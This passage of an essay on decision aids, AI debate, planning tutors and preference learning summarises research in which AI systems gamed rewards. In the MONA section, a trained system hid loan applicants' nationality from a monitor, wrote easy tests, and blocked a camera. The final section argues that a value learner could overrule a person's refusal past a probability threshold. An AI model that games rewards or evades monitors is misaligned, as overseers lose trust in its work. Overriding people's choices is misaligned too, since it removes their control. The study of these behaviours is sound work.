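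*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) tested the approach on 32 general knowledge questions. Business students answered them either directly or in pieces, by estimating probabilities that depended on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attribute this to random errors cancelling out and to fewer extreme answers. But according to *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, researchers have rarely compared forecasts built from parts with forecasts made as a whole. Two of the few comparisons favoured building from parts, but they involved predicting the next values in a series of numbers.

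Patients can also find the questions hard. Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007), in *Medical communication and technology*, filmed 29 consultations in which older patients with an irregular heartbeat decided whether to take warfarin, a drug that lowers the risk of stroke. In one version, the doctor measured patients' values with a "standard gamble", which asks what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 5% to escape a condition values life with it at 0.95, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). These consultations took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 21 for those using paper guidelines, and the gamble typically took over a third of the time. The researchers dropped this version early, after eight filmed consultations, because patients had trouble understanding the gamble. People are also often inconsistent when they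 weigh a sure thing against a risk, as the gamble requires, so the values it produces may themselves contain errors.

A much larger trial had fewer practical problems. *Two decision aids for mode of delivery* (Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues, 2007) studied 742 pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean section. One group received only usual care. A second group also used a program that described the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a third used one that asked how much they valued each outcome and then recommended a type of birth. On a measure of how torn women felt about the decision, the information group scored 6.2 points lower than the usual-care group, and the recommendation group scored 4.0 points lower. The recommendation program therefore had no advantage over information alone on this measure. Among women who received a recommendation, 37% had a vaginal birth,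 compared with 30% under usual care, though a difference of this size could be due to chance. Neither result shows whether the women made better choices.

### Teaching people to plan better

Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, set out to improve people's own planning, which decision analysis leaves unchanged. Earlier courses had taught the rules of probability and expected utility, but Lieder argues that applying these rules to everyday problems takes far more computation than people can manage. Lieder therefore built a computer tutor that teaches shortcuts suited to a particular kind of problem.

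Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tested such tutors in a version of the game where players pay a point for each click that uncovers a reward, then choose a three-step route. Rewards ranged from −4 to 4 at the first step, from −8 to 8 at the second and from −48 to 48 at the third. The best strategy is to check the ends of the routes first and, on finding a 48, to go there without looking at anything on the way. The tutor scored each click by

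loss = value of the best available click − value of the click made

The tutor then made the player wait, longer for larger losses, and highlighted the click they should have made. Other players practised without feedback or learned only which move they should have made. Everyone then took a test without help. On this test, choosing routes at random scored 0 and the best strategy (or an estimate of it in the larger tasks) scored 100. The effect size is the difference between the tutored players and those without feedback, divided by the typical spread between players.

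| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | No feedback | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Harder five-step game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Five-step game, one day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Game with equally large rewards at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 0.61 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

The fourth row comes from a separate tutor for that game. In the first test, all of the benefit came from checking the ends of the routes first. Tutored players did this 97.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for players without feedback.

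The benefit shrank when the task looked different. In the last test, people searched hotel prices to plan a cheap trip that had to end in a city with an airport. Airport hotels varied most in price, so checking the end first again made sense. Tutored players did so on 46.3% of trips, compared with 39.4% for those without feedback, and their scores were not significantly better than those of players given feedback on their moves. Callaway and colleagues expect the training to carry over even less outside the laboratory, where people get no hint that the two tasks are related.

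In a further experiment, neither the waiting time nor the highlighted clicks helped on their own. However, *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes an earlier finding that video demonstrations of the best strategy taught people as well as immediate feedback did. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) extends the tutor to larger problems where players can't observe everything.

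Training can also replace one consistent error with another. Callaway and colleagues found that people carried the strategy they had learned into a new environment where it was not especially useful. In the original game, players could lose at most 12 points over the first two steps, so those who had found a 48-point reward could safely ignore those steps. Someone who plans the same way when they might lose 60 points on the first step will sometimes choose badly, and a value learner could wrongly infer that they don't mind early losses.

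### Letting AI systems argue about the plan

A person who overlooks a branch may see that it matters once someone points it out. AI systems can point out such branches, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. But AI critics sometimes invent problems. In a debate, a second AI system can answer the first, and a human judge decides between them. For example, one system could point out that option B yields 10 on the third step, and the other could object if that were false. The judge would no longer need to notice the third step unaided, but would still have to decide which system was right about it.

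In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in a study with 507 people. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded research. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Some judges read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

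The improvement is smaller than it looks, because judges in the debate condition started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two answers. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Judges' confidence was more informative. Of all the judges who read debates in the single-judge and group discussion conditions, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

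Debate may be least helpful to the people who most need correcting. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7% for sceptical judges, who were more often wrong to begin with.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a simpler aid with 192 people answering hard questions. Participants knew that the AI system, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments made no difference to overall accuracy, but it helped when the system was wrong.

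None of these studies asked people to judge a conditional plan. Each question had two fixed answers, whereas critics of a long plan could raise hundreds of branches, and the judge would have to decide which were likely enough to matter. The gap in ability between the judge and the system also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

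### Judging the parts separately

Judging a long plan in parts can also make it manageable. This partly suits people's abilities, since most participants in the voting experiment chose correctly once they saw the one case that mattered. But people can approve every part of a plan that fails as a whole. For example, a budget of 100 covers either of two stages that cost 60 each, but not both. The success of different parts can also depend on the same thing. Suppose a plan needs two deliveries, each with an 80% chance of arriving on time. If the deliveries are independent, the plan works 64% of the time, but if both travel in the same van, so they arrive together, it works 80% of the time. Decision analysts handle this by asking how likely the second delivery is to be on time if the first one is.

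Such questions help only when someone suspects a connection. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a task where an AI system created a connection that a monitor missed. The system first had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time.

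Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described identical finances as a concern when the researchers changed the applicant's nationality to English. The monitor found almost nothing to penalise because each step looked acceptable on its own, and only the two together broke the rule.

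### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. A system earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each step with the rewards that come later. The method they propose, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes that credit and puts a person's forecast in its place:

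ordinary training maximises: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA maximises: reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, which can be a person or a model of one, gives this estimate without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer can recognise as promising. It gains nothing from preparing a trick for later.

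Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three tasks:

- **Loans.** The system trained with MONA did not use nationality, and scored about as well as it could without it.
- **Programming.** The system wrote tests for a program, then the program itself, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
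- **A grid with a camera.** The system was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in a second box.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked the released data from a neural-network version of the third task. With ordinary training, the system cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of runs.

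Real overseers don't have perfect foresight, so Heath also replaced the perfect approval with predictions from a model trained on examples. The best version never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since these runs had at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment. The result therefore doesn't show how well learned approval could work.

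Short-sighted approval would cause a different problem. An overseer who looks only two steps ahead would prefer the first step of option A (1 now) to that of option B (10 on the third step), so MONA would train the system to take A. Ordinary training on the true rewards would have taught it to take B. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in general terms, using the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder and that MONA would probably never have taught. They also tested inaccurate approval in the camera task and still got good behaviour, but the errors they added were random, unlike those of short-sighted people.

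A developer could let the system look a few steps ahead and use approval only for what comes after. In the example, looking three steps ahead would be enough to find the 10. But in the camera task, looking further ahead also made cheating more likely. The overseer could instead ask a research team or a prediction market for a better forecast. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in such a market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that anything was wrong.

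The overseer also cannot safely rely on simulated hindsight to make up for poor foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the system made from each summary, the system again learned to hide nationality. They therefore recommend approving steps according to how good they seem in advance, and keeping the steps small enough for people to evaluate. In early 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for later ones whose plans people could no longer follow.

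### When the aid steers the judgement

The main objection to all these aids is that they can push people towards a conclusion. The patient with the tablets cannot check that they work 40% of the time. If a program told her 15%, trying them first would come out at 77 and operating now at 78, and she would choose the operation without changing her mind about any outcome. A value learner that recorded her choice might then infer that she minds a six-week delay more than she does.

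The same problem can occur with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes a system's incentive to influence later rewards, but the system still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for instance by making a bad step sound promising.

Letting people check the facts themselves may not be enough. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. Half also had GPT-4's guidance on checking its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI system did not, an advantage that shrinks as the systems improve.

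Several safeguards are meant to keep the person's judgement independent. One is to delay the system's recommendation until people have considered the other information, or to hide which answer it recommends. Another is to present the case for each answer, which helped in Recchia and colleagues' first study when the system was wrong. In decision analysis, the patient or a second doctor can inspect the tree, see that the recommendation depends on whether the tablets work more than 19% of the time, and look up how often they work. The women in the trial on births could not do this because the program hid its tree.

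An AI critic can also keep another system from exploiting a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a system trained on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When the researchers added a critic, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. But they found that without limits on the players, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

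Using several judges can also help. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not help further. But voting can make an error more likely if most people tend to make it. If each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of overlooking the same problem late in a plan, the majority will overlook it 65% of the time.

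Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing every aid with simply deferring to the AI system. People who accept every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time will be right 75% of the time without judging anything. To do better, they have to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

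## When is a departure from expected utility a mistake?

Correcting someone's choice with a decision tree, a tutor or a value learner requires first deciding what counts as an error. This was easy in the examples so far because we assumed that people wanted the plan with the highest expected utility and failed to choose it, but real people may have reasons to choose a different plan.

Suppose Ravi, a laboratory technician, could retrain as a pharmacist. He values his present job at 60. Retraining takes several years and succeeds with probability 0.7. Success is worth 80 to him. If he fails, he can return to similar work, which is worth 40 after the lost years. The plan has an expected utility of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68, and Ravi turns it down.

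The man's refusal looks the same to an observer whatever the reason for it. He may have forgotten that he could go back to his old work, in which case he would value the plan at 56. He may have remembered this and still dread failing. He may also have stopped thinking early, or he may find it hard to picture life as a pharmacist.

### Would he change his mind?

One proposal is that a choice is a mistake if the person would not stand by it after fully understanding it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students, using six axioms, or rules that anyone who maximises expected utility will follow.

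Of the axioms of expected utility, independence matters most for conditional plans. It requires that adding the same branch to two options doesn't change which is better. Backward induction relies on this axiom because each decision is evaluated without considering the branches that did not occur. Suppose someone prefers $23 for certain to an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23. If they have a 20% chance of being offered the first choice, and otherwise get nothing, they will plan to gamble but take the $23 when the offer comes.

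Participants first decided, for each axiom, whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. About 85% accepted the axiom, but only about 10% accepted rules that reversed the axioms, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A". Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not (30% versus 24%). Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change either, both or neither.

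| Rule | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an unchosen option doesn't change the choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| The same choice gets the same answer | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C (transitivity) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Changing a branch both options share doesn't change the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Adding the same branch to both options doesn't change the choice (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
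| Prefer the option with better chances of reaching every amount (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

By this standard, Ravi's refusal was a mistake if he accepts the plan once someone reminds him that he can go back to his old work, but not if he still refuses.

People may also revise a choice because a rule on a screen looks authoritative. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reversed rules to check for this, and in the laboratory people revised their choices to fit them less often than to fit the axioms. But in an online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its reverse in 31% as well. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom and found that people reliably favoured the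 axiom over its reverse only for transitivity and the rule about unchosen options. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for unchosen options, with smaller effects. There is therefore no good evidence that people see it as an error to violate the axiom that backward induction needs. They may disagree with the axiom, or they may not see how their choices break it, since rules about branches are harder to apply.

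Some people break axioms for a reason. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment to make such reasons visible. They left out the reversed rules, let people revise all their choices, and set out the lotteries so that people could compare what each would pay in the same event:

| Probability of the event | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
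|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and lottery 2 only 38%. The dominance rule therefore favours lottery 1. But someone who takes lottery 1 may get nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30, so a person who hates that kind of regret has a reason to take lottery 2.

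Herweg and colleagues found that about 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants, and 52% of these deliberately broke at least one axiom. The 70% figure doesn't show how often people break axioms on purpose in general, because the experiment didn't include the independence axiom and used lotteries chosen to bring out regret. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) found more movement towards the axioms in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. After they showed 596 students the contradictions in their hypothetical retirement investments, the students' revised choices fitted almost all the axioms better on average.

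The numbers in Ravi's plan may leave out regret. If failing would leave him blaming himself for years, that outcome may be worth less than the 40 he gave it. If it is worth less than about 13, the whole plan is worth less than 60, and he maximises expected utility by refusing it. But an observer who is free to add regret, pride or dread whenever a choice needs explaining can make any choice look optimal. The explanation deserves weight only if other evidence supports it, such as how Ravi reacted to an earlier failure.

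### What can an outsider prove?

Bernheim and colleagues avoid the word "mistake" and call a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information, knew the person's aims fully and could optimise perfectly would choose differently. A sensible shortcut can therefore be improvable without being a mistake.

They distinguish three mistakes: misunderstanding the options, failing to find the best option, and pursuing the wrong aim. Evidence can establish a misunderstanding, and sometimes a failure to find the best option, but they doubt that it can ever establish a wrong aim. Suppose someone knows everything about the health risks of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it. Citing the risks again doesn't show that this person is wrong, because they have already taken the risks into account. Likewise, if Ravi knows that failure has a probability of 0.3 but gives it more than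 half the weight in his decision, he will refuse the plan. His refusal departs from expected utility, but no fact about pharmacy shows that it is a mistake.

In their main experiment, people chose between a sure amount and a gamble with nearly the same average payoff. Some first filled in a table of what each option could pay and how likely each payment was. Only 11% of the tables contained an error. People took the sure amount in 75% of the choices where they had filled in the tables correctly and in 67% of those where they had not, so misreading the gamble doesn't explain their caution. In versions without risk, the caution mostly disappeared among people who understood that nothing was uncertain, which counts against Oprea's view that it is largely a response to complexity. But people made many plain errors in those riskless versions that the tables didn't reveal, so the tables may not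 have revealed every error about the gambles either.

Using people's stated confidence to identify mistakes gave the opposite result. Confident people took the sure amount more often, which would make gambling the mistake. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor sign of error, partly because many people explained their uncertainty simply by saying they couldn't know what a gamble would pay. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, asked people who gave that reason what they meant. In 74% of cases, they meant that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which option was best for them. Enke and Graeber suggest that many departures from expected utility may reflect imperfect information about one's own best choice, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes.

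### Did he think as much as he should have?

Under resource rationality, a choice is a mistake only if the person could have used their limited thinking better. Suppose Ravi is inclined to refuse a plan and hasn't looked into what happens after a failure. He sees a one-in-four chance that looking into it would change his mind, and expects to gain 8 points if it does, so looking is worth 2 points on average. If the effort is as bad for him as losing 3 points, he is right to refuse at once, even though the plan is better. If it is only as bad as losing 0.1 points, as seems more likely for a decision about a whole career, he should look before deciding.

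Whether Ravi made a mistake depends on what he could expect before he did the thinking, so the 8 points he lost do not show that he made one. Even if he was right not to work out the branches himself, he can still gain from having a computer do it, which takes almost no time or effort.

This standard and the revision standard can conflict. If looking would have cost 3, Ravi made good use of his time by not looking, yet he would change his mind if he learned the answer.

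### Poor foresight can look like impatience

The benefits of Ravi's plan come years from now, so he may have refused because he cares less about the distant future. But *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) shows that a perfectly patient person who can't see the future clearly would behave in much the same way. The paper compares this person to a driver who sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small, and hits it. The driver misjudged the pothole's size, and hitting it doesn't suggest that he cared less about the impact because it lay in the future.

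In their model, a person imagines a future event and gets a signal of its value, equal to the true value u plus random noise. The variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. The person also knows the average value μ of events of this kind and how much they vary. A sensible person gives a noisy signal less weight and stays closer to the average, so their typical estimate is

μ + D(t) · (u − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

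Here α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period divided by the variance of the true values. If μ is 0, the estimate is D(t) · u, as if the person discounted the future hyperbolically. With α = 0.1 per year, a benefit of 100 in ten years looks like 50, so the person takes 60 now instead. Twenty years earlier, they would have valued the 100 at 100/4 = 25 and the 60 at 60/3 = 20, and planned to wait. They change their mind as a tempted person does, even though they are perfectly patient.

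Evans and colleagues used the same formula for discounting, with k in place of α. A learner built on their model would therefore infer that Ravi refused out of impatience, and would keep favouring early rewards when choosing for him, even where it could predict the later ones.

A choice between an early and a late reward can't separate the two explanations, but other observations can. Someone who expects to give in to temptation may pay to remove the early option in advance. A patient person with poor foresight has no reason to, because they will see more clearly later and want to be free to act on what they see. Paying for commitment therefore suggests a self-control problem, but not paying doesn't rule one out, because a naive discounter, who doesn't foresee the temptation, won't pay either.

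The better test is to help the person foresee the future more clearly. Impatience that comes from poor foresight should shrink with experience of similar choices, more time to think, fewer distractions, or practice in imagining what will happen, while a real preference for earlier rewards should not. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging-like task with the same delays. They also cite a programme that taught older workers about the benefits of claiming their US state pension later, after which early retirement fell by four percentage points.

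Ravi could spend a few weeks alongside a working pharmacist. If he then accepts the plan, he was probably short-sighted before. If he still refuses, we can't tell whether he is impatient or short-sighted, because a few weeks may not have shown him enough, and people can be both.

### Is the plan with the higher expected utility always better?

Comparing 68 with 60 treats Ravi's two options as complete plans. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that real plans are never complete. People make small plans for particular purposes, and anyone can raise a plan's expected utility by adding a step towards an unrelated goal. Suppose learning to sail would add 10. Staying in the job and learning to sail is then worth 70, more than the 68 for retraining alone. Retraining and learning to sail is worth 78, but staying in the job could beat that if Ravi added yet another step. Almost every plan has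 a rival with a higher expected utility, so if a plan had to beat all its rivals, it would never be rational to adopt one.

Pollock argues against forbidding such additions, because combining separate goals is sometimes right. Someone with a one-ton truck who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver may do best to plan two trips, which joins two plans with different goals. Another solution would be to compare only plans that cover the rest of a person's life, since these can't be extended, but no one could construct such a plan.

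Pollock solves this by comparing *master plans*. A master plan combines everything a person has decided to do but has not yet done. A new plan is worth adopting if it improves the master plan. Suppose Ravi spends his evenings looking after his father, which he values at 15, and the course would take up those evenings. Staying is then worth 75 and retraining 68, so he is right to refuse.

Pollock keeps expected utility as the measure and objects only to applying it to one plan at a time. He accepts the ordinary comparison of expected utilities for closed problems with a fixed set of options, such as the baker's. But a value learner usually has information only about the plan under discussion. A learner without information about Ravi's father will infer that Ravi dislikes pharmacy or fears risk, and no model of planning errors will correct that inference.

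### Is there a settled preference to find?

So far, we have assumed that Ravi has wants of his own, which he either follows or fails to follow. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question this assumption. They criticise economists who treat departures from standard theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this "preference purification" assumes a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors. They object that economists take this inner agent's rationality for granted without explaining its psychology.

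Suppose Ravi accepts the plan when an adviser tells him that seven in ten people succeed, but refuses it when told that three in ten fail. He knows that the two statements mean the same thing, but the first makes him hopeful and the second makes him anxious. He can recognize by reasoning more carefully that his choices are inconsistent, but he can't determine that way whether to act on the hope or the anxiety. He may have no underlying preference for an economist to uncover.

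Inverse reinforcement learning has the same two parts, with the reward function as the inner agent and the planner as the shell. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. The objection from Infante and colleagues goes further, since it implies that for some choices there may be no true division between them.

Some corrections don't depend on an inner agent, though. If Ravi believes that he can't return to laboratory work when he can, his belief is false whatever the structure of his mind. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more general defence by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that fits with the person's other attitudes, which requires no second reasoner. This answers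 the psychological complaint, but Ravi could make his attitudes fit together either by always accepting the plan or by always refusing it. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had criticised their paper, does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply a similar doubt to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. Ravi may care about his family's security and about doing useful work without having a rate at which he would trade one for the other. If a learner fits a reward function to his choices, the function will imply a rate that he doesn't have.

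They also deny that rational people must maximise expected utility. A standard argument for the theory is that a trader can exploit anyone who breaks its axioms. Suppose Ravi ranks neither career above the other. He might swap his job plus £100 for a place on the course, then swap the place for the job alone, losing £100. But he can avoid this by remembering what he gave up and refusing the second swap, so he doesn't need a complete ranking to avoid exploitation. Expected utility theory also does not determine which preferences are acceptable.

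Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its role, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant. They accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

Under the proposal, an assistant still has to interpret people's choices. A good assistant to Ravi has to know whether he refused because of his father or because he forgot that he could go back. But it would treat his preferences as one guide to serving him well, instead of as a quantity to maximise. People may also disagree about how far a good assistant should press someone who seems to be making a mistake, so negotiating the standards would raise part of the original question again.

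### When the learner and the person disagree

Suppose a value learner concludes that Ravi would be better off retraining, but he refuses. Under every standard here, the learner should first tell him that he could return to his old work and ask what else he would have to give up to take the course. If he still refuses after that, the standards differ on what the learner should do next.

Under the revision standard, the learner should now record the refusal as what he wants, provided he had a fair chance to change his mind. The learner should let him question its figures as easily as his own choice. It could also check that he isn't just as easily persuaded by a bad argument, as many people were when shown the reverse of the independence axiom. If he agrees with the reasoning and still refuses, as people did in over a third of Nielsen and Rehbeck's conflicts, the learner should not rule out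 either explanation.

If a mistake means a poor use of limited thinking, the preference learner may still treat retraining as the better option for the person, because following an explanation also takes effort. The learner should make the explanation easier to follow, and should infer little about what the person wants from choices he had no good reason to think about for long.

If Ravi has no settled preference, the learner should give him both descriptions of the risk, not just the one likely to get the answer it expects, and help him work out which of his reasons matter more. His decision then partly creates his preference, so the learner should not treat it as evidence of what he wanted all along.

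The learner must still decide whether to overrule his refusal. If he is mistaken, enrolling him would gain him 8 points. If he truly dreads failing and the plan is worth only 50 to him, he would lose 10. On these numbers alone, the learner should overrule him once it is more than 56% sure that he is mistaken. Bernheim and colleagues argue that overruling a free choice requires a much higher standard of proof, and that a false alarm should count as worse than a missed error. A value learner has a further reason for caution, because its certainty is only as reliable as its planner model.
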